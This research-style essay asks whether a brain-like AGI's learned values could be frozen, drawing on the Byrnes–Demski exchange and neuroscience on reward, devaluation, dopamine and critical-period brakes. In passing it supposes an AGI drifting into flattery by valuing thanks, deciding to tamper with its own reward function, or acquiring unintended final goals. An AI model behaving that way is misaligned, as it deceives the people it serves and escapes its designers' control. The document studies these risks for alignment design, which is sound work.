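In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes argued that an AGI would have to keep updating its value function while in use, or it wouldn't be able to think well. Suppose it learns from a conversation that one can try to solve an equation by differentiating both sides. To use this idea, it has to learn when it is worth trying. Differentiating both sides of x² = x gives 2x = 1, which leads to a wrong answer, but the step is valid when the two sides are equal for every x. Byrnes thought the AGI would learn this by assigning a value to the idea and adjusting that value in different contexts.

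Byrnes's other example is an AGI that wants to invent a better microscope and notices that it could do so if it had a smaller laser. It now needs to value inventing a smaller laser as a subgoal. He argued that if its value function can't change, it has no way to break a large problem into pieces.

This counts against the simplest proposal in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which is to stop the learning of desires at a set time. It counts less against a lock that still lets minor new desires form.

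Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on the 2021 essay that he doubted an AGI needed to update its weights during use. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already pick up a new idea in a conversation and apply it with its weights unchanged, and Demski thought a separate memory could keep such ideas for later. He found the examples of differentiation and the laser more interesting, but considered it plausible that some new architecture, which he didn't describe, would handle them too. Byrnes accepted that many reasonable people agreed with Demski, but remained sceptical that a model like GPT-3 could do what an AGI needs to do without some updating of its weights.

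Even if Demski is right that the weights don't need to keep learning, the agent's valuations still change. An agent with fixed weights that reads about a mathematical trick must still judge when to try it, and it makes that judgment in its temporary activity. Its designers could freeze every weight in the value function and still find that the agent had come to value smaller lasers more highly.

Demski also questioned whether there would be a separate value function to freeze. He thought machine-learning engineers would more likely make value another output of the same neural network as the world model. Byrnes agreed that this fairly described ordinary networks, but said he had been thinking of more brain-like ones, which break a scene into meaningful pieces.

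### What a correct value function would be

Demski also objected to Byrnes's warning that an agent's value function might differ from its reward function. Demski replied that the two should differ. An agent rewarded for being high up, for example, should still give the top of a slide a low value, because it will soon be at the bottom. A designer should want the value function to solve the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless and changed his wording.

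By this standard, a perfect value function that has been frozen stops being perfect when the world changes, because the solution to the equation changes too. Demski suggested that a value function counts as aligned if its predictions are reliably good and catastrophically bad ones are extremely rare. The agent at the two doors would fail this test if something worse than an empty room were behind the left door.

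Demski's standard also suggests holding the reward function fixed and letting everything else follow from it. This is the easiest option to build, but it does not fix everything the agent values. Byrnes points out that reward functions and value functions take different inputs. A reward function scores whatever its programmers have connected it to, such as a button or a camera, while a value function applies to anything the agent can think about. People can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, or the idea of brain surgery that would change their own sense of reward, though no innate detector for taste or pain responds to either idea. Many different value functions are consistent with the same history of rewards but assign different values to ideas like these. An agent could therefore keep the same reward function for its whole life and still change its mind about whether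 to tamper with that function.

### Fixed ends and recalculated means

The laser seems valuable only because of the microscope. Philosophers call the value of a means *instrumental* and the value of something wanted for its own sake *final*. A designer might answer Byrnes's 2021 argument by fixing final preferences and letting the agent recalculate instrumental values from its current knowledge.

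With successor features, it is straightforward to hold preference weights fixed while predictions keep updating. Suppose an agent has one preference weight, 10 for a working microscope, and thinks its present equipment has a 10% chance of producing one in the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its current position is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. Then it learns that a smaller laser would raise the chance to 80%. Having the laser is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so the agent has good reason to invent one. If it later hears of a design that works just as well without the laser, the laser loses its advantage, but the weight on a working microscope is still 10.

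The same goes for differentiating both sides of an equation. If the agent has a fixed preference for solving equations correctly, the technique's worth depends on how often it leads to a correct solution, which is a fact about mathematics. Byrnes's argument therefore holds for the value function as a whole, but it doesn't show that an agent's final preferences must change.

Byrnes's own account of planning offers some support. The moon fan could come to like a NASA mission without first learning to value it separately. Likewise, an AGI could find the plan "build a smaller laser for the microscope" appealing without storing any value for lasers, as long as it kept the microscope in mind.

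Neither a person nor a machine can trace every small decision in a long project forward to its final effects, so agents need shortcuts, which a value function provides. An agent with successor features can store these shortcuts as predictions, separate from its preferences. But it then has to learn a prediction for each feature its preferences cover, and each one can go out of date, whereas an ordinary critic learns a single number.

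The designers would also have to state the final preferences. A participant in a discussion of *reward function design a starter pack* asks why anyone who could write down an AGI's motivation perfectly would still use reinforcement learning, since they could put that motivation straight into the planner. Stating preferences is easy enough for food and shelter, but nobody yet knows how to do it for human flourishing.

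### When means and ends share one number

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that the human brain's value function doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between instrumental and final goals. An example from his exchange with Demski shows how an instrumental goal might come to be valued for itself. Byrnes puts on his shoes because he pictures himself eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips to the candy store, this may become a habit, with part of the candy's value now attached to putting on the shoes, so that doing so feels worthwhile without any thought of candy.

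He has since become less sure of the general claim. In January 2026 he deleted a passage from his introductory series which argued that the two kinds of preference seem to be mixed together, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. He didn't say which parts were which, so it isn't clear how much of the 2021 claim he would still defend.

If the claim is right, the values of a brain-like AGI that copied this feature would be hard to lock. Suppose it stores a single number, 7.2, for the smaller laser, with no record that the number came from the microscope. A lock on all its values would keep the laser at 7.2 after the microscope was finished, and the AGI might go on making lasers that nobody needed. Without a lock, the laser's value could fade as it should, but the same learning could also reduce the value of the microscope, or of anything else.

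Locking only the ends requires knowing which values are ends. Byrnes imagines a programmer who cares a great deal about climate change and wants an AGI to do what the programmer wants. Ideally, the AGI would work on climate change only as a means of being helpful. But it might come to want a solution for its own sake, and locking its values then would make the mistake permanent.

An AGI doesn't have to copy the brain in this respect. Byrnes has suggested giving it a separate critic for each of its built-in drives, such as curiosity and altruism. The designers' code would combine the critics' estimates, perhaps as a weighted average. This has the same form as successor features, with the drives in place of food and shelter. The designers could hold the weights fixed or change them at any time. Having separate critics would also let them see which drive had made a plan attractive, even if they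 couldn't understand the plan.

Such weights would separate the drives from one another, but each critic would still mix means and ends within its own drive. The altruism critic would have to keep learning what helps people, and it might learn to assign high value to whatever earns thanks. The AGI would then have become a flatterer even though the weight on altruism had not changed.

### Values in the choice of categories

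An agent may also have values that locking its rewards or weights could not hold fixed, as the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024). She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that meat and dairy have to be kept apart, and her feelings agree with her new beliefs. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts her days from sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might choose a different meal.

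In reinforcement learning, these questions correspond to the state space, the way an agent divides the world into situations and options before assigning them values. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her religious life because they survive in how she divides up her choices. Aronowitz concedes that an ideal agent could work out the best categories from its explicit values and expectations, in which case the categories would add nothing. But human categories also come from things like habit, the layout of buildings and error.

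One could reply that Masha has only kept some old habits of attention, and that her values are what she would endorse if asked. Aronowitz allows that a narrower notion of caring like this may be useful, but it doesn't cover everything that steers an agent's choices. In a brain-like AGI, the categories would belong to the world model, which has to keep learning. If the AGI stopped distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, for example, its plans could change a great deal while every preference weight stayed the same.

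## Whether the brain stores value apart from knowledge

Programmers design an agent with successor features to store its preferences separately from its predictions. Researchers must determine by experiment whether the brain has a similar division. If the brain mixes value with knowledge, an AGI that copied it closely might have no separate store of values that its designers could keep fixed.

A brain could keep its source of reward separate from everything it learns and still mix learned value with knowledge.

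### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Anatomy gives some evidence that reward comes from circuits separate from those that learn. Byrnes points out in *Two subsystems* that the brain processes taste both in the gustatory cortex, which learns, and in the brainstem, where he thinks evolution has wired particular tastes to particular reactions. The innate circuits also respond to the state of the body. When an animal is underfed, they make it feel hungry and start rewarding the cortex for getting food.

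If this is right, a change in the body should change what an animal wants before the animal has learned anything new. Robinson and Berridge tested this on 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube put salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

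One night the researchers gave the rats injections that produce the salt craving that comes with a severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the salt lever appeared, but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They were as keen on the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one.

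Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this. Suppose the salt lever had a stored value of −2. The update changes that number only after new experience, and the rats had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium, so the value should still have been −2. They must have remembered that the lever led to a salty taste, and something must have given that taste a new worth. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula which, if one leaves out later rewards, is:

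worth of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value and κ describes the state of the body. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever's worth stays at −2. If the shortage raises log κ to 5, the worth becomes 3.

Several days later, when the rats had normal sodium levels again, the lever lost some of its appeal. Their last taste of the strong salt water had been pleasant, so learning from experience can't easily explain this change either. Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats see a lever as attractive, but it didn't make the third lever more attractive.

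The training signal changes in the same way as the behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports recordings from dopamine neurons, which are widely thought to broadcast the error δ. A salty taste lowered these neurons' activity below its usual level in rats with normal sodium levels, but produced larger peaks than sugar did in rats short of sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models this with an agent whose reward depends on how far its body is from a healthy balance.

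These findings support a separate source of reward, but they don't show that all the recalculation happens there. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons. When the lever appeared during a shortage, the protein increased most in the nucleus accumbens, by about 1,700%. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, which Byrnes counts among the regions that learn.

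The experiment also shows that a fixed reward function doesn't guarantee fixed valuations. The rats could have followed one innate rule throughout, that salt is good when the body lacks it and bad otherwise. A change in their bodies alone made a cue that had repelled them strongly attractive.

### Changing a choice without new practice

Rats can also revise their choices when a reward becomes unpleasant. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let some rats eat the pellets just before an injection that made them ill. When these rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats that had been made ill at a different time. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing it led to something nasty. They had apparently combined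 two things they already knew, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are bad.

Researchers call this outcome devaluation. It rules out the idea that rats rely only on a stored value for each action, but they may still rely on one partly. Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, model a similar experiment in which a light comes before the food. Their model rat mixes a value that it works out on the spot with one that it has stored:

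V(light) = 0.2 × P(food|light) × V(food) + 0.8 × V_stored(light)

In the model, P(food|light), the probability that food follows the light, is 0.9. If the food and the stored value of the light are both worth 1, the light is worth 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98. If the food's value then falls to −1 while the rat is away from the light, the light is worth −0.18 + 0.8 = 0.62. The model rat keeps some of its old interest in the light because the stored value hasn't changed.

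When an animal's needs change, it may also have to taste a reward again before it changes its choices. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes hungry rats that learned to earn pellets with one action and sugar water with another. When the researchers made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

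The salt rats needed no such chance. One difference is that they were responding to a cue, whereas the thirsty rats had to choose an action to earn a reward. How close the action is to the reward also seems to matter. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar water. Straight after a session with the sugar water, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later. In a test the next day, without any sugar water, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action if they had tasted the sugar water again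 after the illness.

Not everyone agrees that rats need this second taste. Robert Rescorla found that one bout of illness was enough to make rats avoid the action that had earned the spoiled food. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the actions in Rescorla's apparatus were closer to the reward, because his rats didn't have to push a panel to reach it.

If Balleine and colleagues are right, a rat stores something like a value for sugar water, separately from its knowledge of how to get it. This stored value resembles a preference weight. Their work is probably the best behavioural evidence for a separate store of learned value, but the rat has to learn the value and keep revising it.

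### Whether the innate circuits are fixed

The source of reward may also depend partly on learning. Burton and Balleine describe experiments in which rat pups that had gone without food didn't look for any unless they had previously eaten while hungry. The same was true of thirst and water. In another study, young rats that went hungry for the first time ate much less than they needed, though they soon learned to eat more.

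The pups' brains may have rewarded eating from birth, but the pups would still have had to eat while hungry to find that out. But the result does suggest that being born with hunger isn't the same as being born with a desire for food. Salt may be a special case, since the adult rats wanted it in a state that was new to them.

In songbirds, one kind of reward depends on memory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. According to the Asterisk essay, the young bird's dopamine neurons fire when a note comes closer to the remembered song. The urge to copy may be innate, but the brain can't score a note without the learned song. If the bird had heard a different tutor, the same note might have led to a different reward.

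When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the song stops changing. This is a natural example of gated updating, though it protects a skill rather than a value.

Since the innate circuits also keep some plasticity of their own, calling the brain's reward function fixed would be an exaggeration.

### A map in a region known for value

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region just above the eyes, once looked like a good candidate for a store of learned value. Damage to it makes animals worse at adjusting their choices, and many of its neurons respond to the value of what an animal expects. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes a rival theory that arose in the early 2010s, which holds that the OFC represents the structure of a task, meaning its possible states and how one leads to another.

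Wilson and colleagues defend this theory and think the OFC matters most when an animal can't tell which state it is in just by looking. In one experiment they discuss, monkeys chose between two options, with a five-second wait between choices, and the food was always at the option they had not chosen last time. Healthy monkeys chose correctly about 90% of the time, while monkeys with OFC damage did no better than chance even after 2,000 trials. Without the delay, the damaged monkeys could learn the task. Evidently they could still learn which choice was worth making, but had trouble using their memory of the last choice to tell which state they were in.

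Damage to the OFC also abolishes the effect of outcome devaluation. Rats without a working OFC respond to a light just as eagerly after the food it predicts has become sickening. This result alone could mean either that the rats have lost the value of the food or that they can't think ahead from the light to the food. The monkeys' success without a delay favours the second explanation.

Recordings of individual neurons also fit the theory. When particular odours predicted whether rats would get a reward, about 77% of OFC neurons responded selectively to odours. In a similar task where reward depended on whether an odour matched the one before it, only 15% were selective for odours, while 63% distinguished matches from non-matches. The map therefore contains whichever distinctions help to predict reward, so it depends partly on what the animal wants.

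Human brain scans suggest something similar. In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space* (2016), Schuck, Cai and colleagues gave people a task with 16 states and had them remember some of the states' features. The researchers could identify these hidden states from patterns of activity in the OFC.

Wilson and colleagues place learned values mainly in the striatum, much as Byrnes does. If the OFC held only a map, value and knowledge would therefore be stored in different places, which would help a designer. Values would still depend on the map, though. Suppose food alternates between a left-hand and a right-hand box. An animal whose map has a state for each arrangement can store two sets of values and switch between them. An animal with a single state for both has to unlearn its old preference every time the food moves. The two animals can end up with different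 values even if they have the same reward function and learning rate.

The OFC seems to carry value as well as the map. Zhou, Schoenbaum and colleagues (2019) recorded OFC neurons in rats working through sequences of odours. The neurons' combined activity reflected both the rat's place in the sequence and how much reward it could expect there. The researchers could separate the two signals statistically, but that would not be enough for a designer who wanted to reduce plasticity for value alone, because the same population of neurons carried both.

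Monkeys show another way that value and knowledge mix. In *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* (2025), an option's value depended on the context, and many OFC neurons encoded value in only one of the two contexts. The paper also notes striking differences between OFC activity in rodents and in primates, so it may be unwise to rely too much on rat studies.

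Two studies suggest that value signals in the OFC help animals learn. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) links the region in mice to updating a food's value when hunger changes. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) combines recordings with experiments that switch the region off at particular moments, and concludes that rats use its value signal to update their strategy rather than to compare options. Freezing these signals might therefore interfere with the learning that shapes later choices without affecting current ones.

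A finer division within the OFC is still possible. Wilson and colleagues mention evidence that the part nearer the midline deals more with economic value and the outer part more with planning and assigning credit.

### Dopamine and neutral facts

Several experiments suggest that dopamine doesn't train only values. If so, a designer who copied the brain's learning system and blocked its equivalent of dopamine to freeze values might also disrupt the world model's learning.

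Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, first taught 16 rats that a light came before a sound. They then played a new tone together with the light. Rats normally learn little about the tone, because the light already predicts the sound. In eight of the rats, the researchers used a laser to activate dopamine neurons for one second as the sound began. These rats did learn that the tone predicted the sound, even though neither had yet been linked to reward.

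Next, the researchers followed the sound with food. When the rats later heard the tone, those that had received the dopamine bursts went to look for food. But they wouldn't press a lever to hear the tone, as they would for the sound that had come directly before food. The bursts had taught them a fact about the tone without making it desirable. A second experiment, with 28 rats and more bursts, also failed to give a neutral cue any value of its own.

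This is hard to reconcile with a teaching signal devoted to value, but it supports the idea that value and knowledge can be separate once an animal has learned them. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) found in *Preconditioned cues have no value* that, even without lasers, rats will work for a cue paired directly with food but not for one they connect with food only by inference.

The lasers might have produced an unnatural effect, so other researchers have studied the brain's own dopamine. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors before teaching them that one neutral cue followed another. The drugs weakened this learning.

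Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in 14 rats as they were presented with pairs of neutral cues, one after the other, without reward. The response to the second cue in each pair, which the rats could predict, faded faster than the response to the first, and growing familiarity alone can't explain the difference. When the researchers reversed the order of the cues in five other rats, the response to the cues that had been second returned immediately.

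The researchers also switched off the OFC in eight of the 14 rats after one of the cues had been followed by food. These rats still looked for food when they heard that cue, but when they heard the cue that used to come before it, they no longer inferred that food would follow. They had kept a directly learned value but lost the use of a fact, which is good evidence that the two can be separated, even though dopamine had responded to surprises of both kinds.

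Recording these dopamine signals can't prove that they cause the learning. Costa and colleagues discuss the alternative that dopamine has to be present for the brain to learn about neutral cues but doesn't determine what the brain learns. Dopamine does also affect value. The rats in the laser experiments pressed a lever to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, and *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that activating such neurons creates signals of value in the neurons they influence. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) concludes that recent findings have complicated the standard account without overturning it.

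Different dopamine signals may also go to different parts of the striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to go left or right depending on a sound. In the rear part of the striatum, the dopamine signal reflected how unexpected the mouse's own action was. For example, if the brain predicted a left turn with 50% probability and the mouse turned left, the prediction error would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After practice had raised the probability to 95%, the error would be 0.05. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not change this signal, but it did change dopamine in the lower front part of the striatum. Stimulating dopamine release in the rear part made the mice more likely to repeat an action after the same sound.

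A designer could perhaps use this arrangement to block a value signal without blocking a habit signal. Separating values from facts would be harder. Costa and colleagues found that the nucleus accumbens responds to surprising neutral cues, and dopamine there also signals unexpected reward. Blocking dopamine there would probably affect both.

### What a designer could copy

A designer could copy the brain's separate source of reward with some confidence. The reward function could use readings such as battery charge, as the brain uses sodium levels. The designer would have to decide which valuations should depend on such readings. A liking for electricity should vary with the charge, but a dislike of deceiving people presumably shouldn't.

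Researchers disagree about whether the brain has a separate store of learned value, so it is less clear how to copy one. Burton and Balleine propose that one network, which includes the amygdala, the insular cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), handles the worth of outcomes, while another, centred on the striatum, handles knowledge of what actions lead to. That division would be useful, but it is less clean because the OFC also holds a map of the task, which is a kind of knowledge.

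A designer who wanted a store of value that could be locked would probably have to build one on purpose, as with successor features, which would make that part of the machine less like a brain. The devaluation experiments suggest keeping the value of an outcome separate from the actions that produce it, and being careful about which values to lock. If the rats' liking for sugar pellets had been locked, they would have kept working for a food they associated with illness.

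## How the brain closes critical periods

Experience shapes some brain circuits most strongly during a critical period, which ends at a certain age, when the circuit becomes much less plastic. This resembles the simplest proposal for an AGI, which is to let it learn for a while and then stop the updates. Neuroscientists have studied critical periods most closely in the visual cortex, where they know a good deal about what starts the period, what ends it and how to reopen it.

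### Two eyes competing for the same neurons

In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel described kittens that had grown up with one eye shut. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens few still responded to the eye that had been shut. The balance between the eyes is known as ocular dominance, and researchers can measure it with an index:

index = (C − I) / (C + I)

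C is how strongly neurons respond to the eye on the opposite side of the head, and I is how strongly they respond to the eye on the same side. If the responses are 6 and 3 spikes per second, the index is 3/9, or about 0.33. If someone covers the opposite eye for a few days and the responses become 4 and 5, the index falls to −1/9, or about −0.11, which means the neurons have shifted towards the open eye.

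In rodents, this shift happens easily only at a certain age. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* (Bernard and Prochiantz, 2016) reports that the window opens about 20 days after birth, a week after the eyes open. It peaks around day 30 and then closes quickly. In kittens, the peak comes at four to five weeks, and *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* places the end between four and eight months.

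Children have a similar window. If one eye sends poor signals early in life and goes untreated, the child can develop amblyopia, or lazy eye, a lasting loss of sharp vision. Nabel and Morishita (2013), in *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity*, estimate that 2–5% of people have it. They describe the closing of the window as normally useful, because the brain keeps a well-adjusted circuit without relearning it. In amblyopia, however, the brain keeps a circuit that has adjusted to bad input.

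### Inhibition opens the window

In the cortex, excitatory connections mature before inhibitory ones. The critical period begins when parvalbumin cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, mature. These cells fire rapidly and release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, onto the cell bodies of nearby excitatory neurons.

Inhibition starts this period of rapid change because the signals from the two eyes compete for the same neurons, and the circuit can register the difference between them only when excitation and inhibition are suitably balanced. In support of this account, *Boosting visual cortex function and plasticity with acetylcholine to enhance visual perception* describes studies in which stimulating GABA receptors made the critical period begin early. Blocking the same receptors in adults restored some plasticity. So the circuit needs a certain amount of inhibition before it can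 change readily, but adult levels appear to be too high.

During a critical period, experience alters the brain's wiring. According to *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses*, the axons that carry signals from a closed eye pull back their branches in the cortex. In cats, closing one eye for seven to ten days near the peak of the critical period can shrink that eye's share of the cortical surface to about 20%.

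The timing depends on experience as well as age. Animals raised in darkness have immature parvalbumin cells for longer, and their critical period lasts longer too.

### Four kinds of brake

Many neuroscientists now think that the adult cortex keeps its ability to rewire but that several molecular "brakes" hold it back.

**Perineuronal nets** are dense meshes of sugars and proteins that form around certain neurons, mostly parvalbumin cells in the rodent cortex, with holes where other neurons make contact. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021) describes a backbone made of a long sugar molecule, hyaluronan. Proteins with sugar side chains, called chondroitin sulfate proteoglycans, attach to it, and link proteins hold the two together. In many brain regions, the nets finish forming as the critical period ends.

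A feedback loop helps keep the nets in place. A protein called Otx2, which reaches the cortex from other tissues, enters parvalbumin cells and promotes the growth of their nets. The nets in turn capture more Otx2. Bernard and Prochiantz suggest that a small amount of Otx2 opens the critical period and a larger amount closes it. When researchers blocked the capture of Otx2 in adult mice, the nets thinned and plasticity returned.

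Myelin, the fatty insulation around axons, contains proteins that inhibit neurons from growing new connections, partly by binding to the Nogo receptor on the neurons' surface. Myelin in the visual cortex matures as the critical period ends. Mice without the Nogo receptor have normal plasticity during the critical period but can keep it until they are 120 days old. In a more direct test, *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex* reports that preventing adolescent mice from producing new myelin-making cells left their visual cortex more plastic in adulthood. However, *Experience-Dependent Changes in Myelin Basic Protein Expression* notes that stimulating surroundings increase both plasticity and myelin in the part of the adult cortex that handles touch.

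The protein Lynx1 binds to receptors for acetylcholine, a transmitter that promotes plasticity, and makes them less responsive. Nabel and Morishita describe mice that lacked Lynx1 and had one eye closed throughout the critical period. The mice regained normal vision as adults after researchers simply reopened the eye.

When Lynx1 begins to act is less clear. *Lynx Prototoxins* reports that its levels in the visual cortex rise at the end of the critical period. But *Nicotinic Modulation of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Rat Somatosensory Cortex across Development* found that in rats, Lynx1's messenger RNA, the template for making the protein, rose most in the second week after birth, before the critical period had opened. The amount of messenger RNA therefore can't by itself explain when the period closes.

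**Epigenetic changes.** Cells wrap their DNA around proteins, and tightly wrapped genes are mostly inactive. As the cortex matures, the wrapping changes, so the same experience no longer activates the same genes. Nabel and Morishita list drugs that loosen the wrapping among the treatments that increase plasticity in the adult visual cortex, along with the antidepressant fluoxetine. Epigenetic changes are the least specific of the four brakes because they affect many genes at once and could act through any of the others.

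Removing just one brake often restores some plasticity. Apparently the brakes are not redundant, and the adult state depends on several of them continuing to work.

### Dissolving the nets

The best-known evidence that adult brains keep the ability to rewire comes from an experiment with chondroitinase ABC, a bacterial enzyme that cuts the sugar side chains in the nets. In *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex*, Pizzorusso, Medini and colleagues (2002) injected the enzyme into adult rats and then closed one eye. The neurons' responses shifted towards the open eye, as they would have in young rats. Adults that did not receive the enzyme showed no such shift.

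The enzyme can also help repair old damage. In *Structural and functional recovery from early monocular deprivation in adult rats*, Pizzorusso and Berardi (2006) studied adult rats that had lost vision in one eye because it was closed early in life. They gave the rats the enzyme, opened the weak eye and closed the strong one. The rats' ocular dominance and sharpness of vision recovered completely.

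These experiments can't show by themselves that the nets are responsible, because the enzyme cuts the same sugar chains everywhere. Only about 2% of the brain's chondroitin sulfate proteoglycans are in nets, and the rest are spread loosely between cells. Better evidence comes from mice that lack a link protein, Crtl1, and have a normal total amount of these proteoglycans but poorly formed nets. Their visual cortex stays plastic in adulthood.

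How the nets restrain plasticity is still uncertain. *Impact of Perineuronal Nets on Electrophysiology of Parvalbumin Interneurons* reviews one study in which the enzyme strengthened some inhibition in slices of visual cortex, and another in which the researchers thought it had weakened inhibition in awake rats. One clue comes from *Chondroitinase and Antidepressants Promote Plasticity by Releasing TRKB*, in which the enzyme restored plasticity in ordinary four-month-old mice, but not in mice whose parvalbumin cells had less TRKB, a receptor for a growth factor. The sugars in the nets may also help start the critical period. *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity* (Hou, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) links them to both its beginning and its end.

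The results in cats are much weaker. In *Effects of Digesting Chondroitin Sulfate Proteoglycans on Plasticity*, Vorobyov, Kwok and colleagues kept one eye closed until the cats were about three and a half months old, then reopened it and injected the enzyme into one side of the visual cortex in 12 of them. The number of cells with a main component of the nets fell by 85%, so the enzyme clearly worked. But two weeks later the reopened eye had regained only a little influence in some cats and none in others.

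One difference is that the cats had both eyes open, whereas the recovering rats had to use the weak eye. Dissolving the nets may permit change without causing the right change. That can't fully explain the results, since the mice without Lynx1 recovered with both eyes open. Still, if a designer unlocked an agent's values to correct a mistake, the agent would also need experiences that moved its values in the right direction.

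The adult brain can loosen the nets itself. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* reports that when adult animals return to the light after a period in darkness, MMP-9, one of the brain's own enzymes, becomes active around synapses and plasticity returns.

### Light, a stress hormone and astrocytes

If the nets close the critical period, something must trigger their formation. In *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* (May 2026), Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues traced this trigger partly to a hormone. They compared mice raised in normal light with mice raised in darkness at five ages, measuring which genes were active and which stretches of DNA were accessible in 70,907 cells of the visual cortex.

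In most cell types, light opened DNA where the usual activity-related proteins bind. In astrocytes, star-shaped support cells that wrap around blood vessels and synapses, light mainly opened sites for the glucocorticoid receptor. This receptor responds to corticosterone, the main stress hormone in mice. Corticosterone in the blood rose at about 14 days of age, when the eyes open, and rose less in mice kept in darkness. The hormone activated the receptor, which attached to thousands of places in the astrocytes' DNA. About half of the genes whose activity changes as astrocytes mature depended on the receptor to change normally.

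The researchers then deleted the receptor from astrocytes in newborn mice. By day 35 the nets around parvalbumin cells were thinner than usual. Giving corticosterone to mice in darkness partly restored their nets. So light plausibly affects the nets through corticosterone acting on astrocytes.

One experiment used mice past the usual critical period. Gegenhuber and colleagues deleted the receptor from astrocytes in the visual cortex when the mice were 30 to 40 days old, waited for the deletion to take effect, and closed one eye for three or four days. Visual responses shifted towards the open eye in five mice without the receptor, but not in four control mice. Deleting the receptor made no difference to visual responses in mice that had both eyes open throughout, so the deletion had allowed the circuit to change without changing it directly.

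The groups were small. The experiment shows that the receptor helps to *keep* adult plasticity low, but not that the rise in corticosterone ends the critical period at the normal time, and the paper claims only that the process "may regulate" closure. In human tissue, the DNA sites that this receptor uses become steadily more accessible in astrocytes from late pregnancy to adolescence, which suggests that people have a similar mechanism but doesn't test it.

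Astrocytes appear to stabilise circuits in more than one way. According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes stabilize circuits in adult mouse brain*, a December 2025 mouse study found that they also secrete a protein that suppresses plasticity in adulthood. The Salk Institute (2025) identifies the protein as CCN1.

The brain's method resembles gated updating more than a timer. Experience helps supply the signal that ends a critical period, and the brain then has to maintain the closed state. An AGI might similarly stop learning a value only after it had met the relevant situations, but the value could change again if the processes keeping it fixed failed.

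### Nets and the memory of fear

The brakes described so far act on vision, which in a brain-like AGI would belong to the world model. The best evidence that they also act on a valuation comes from fear learning. If a mouse hears a burst of noise just before a shock, it learns to freeze at the noise. If the noise then comes many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which is called extinction.

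In adults, the old fear can return weeks after extinction, or when the animal goes back to where it received the shocks. Suppose the noise has a learned value of −5. Extinction in an adult seems to leave the −5 in place and add a second memory worth +5, so the total is 0. When the second memory fades or doesn't apply, the −5 shows again. In very young mice, extinction seems to remove the −5 itself.

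*Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (Gogolla et al., 2009) linked this difference to nets in the amygdala, a region important for learned fear. The number of nets there rises sharply between about 16 and 23 days of age, just when fear becomes hard to erase. The researchers dissolved the nets in adult mice before teaching them to fear the noise. The mice learned the fear normally, but extinction now removed it permanently.

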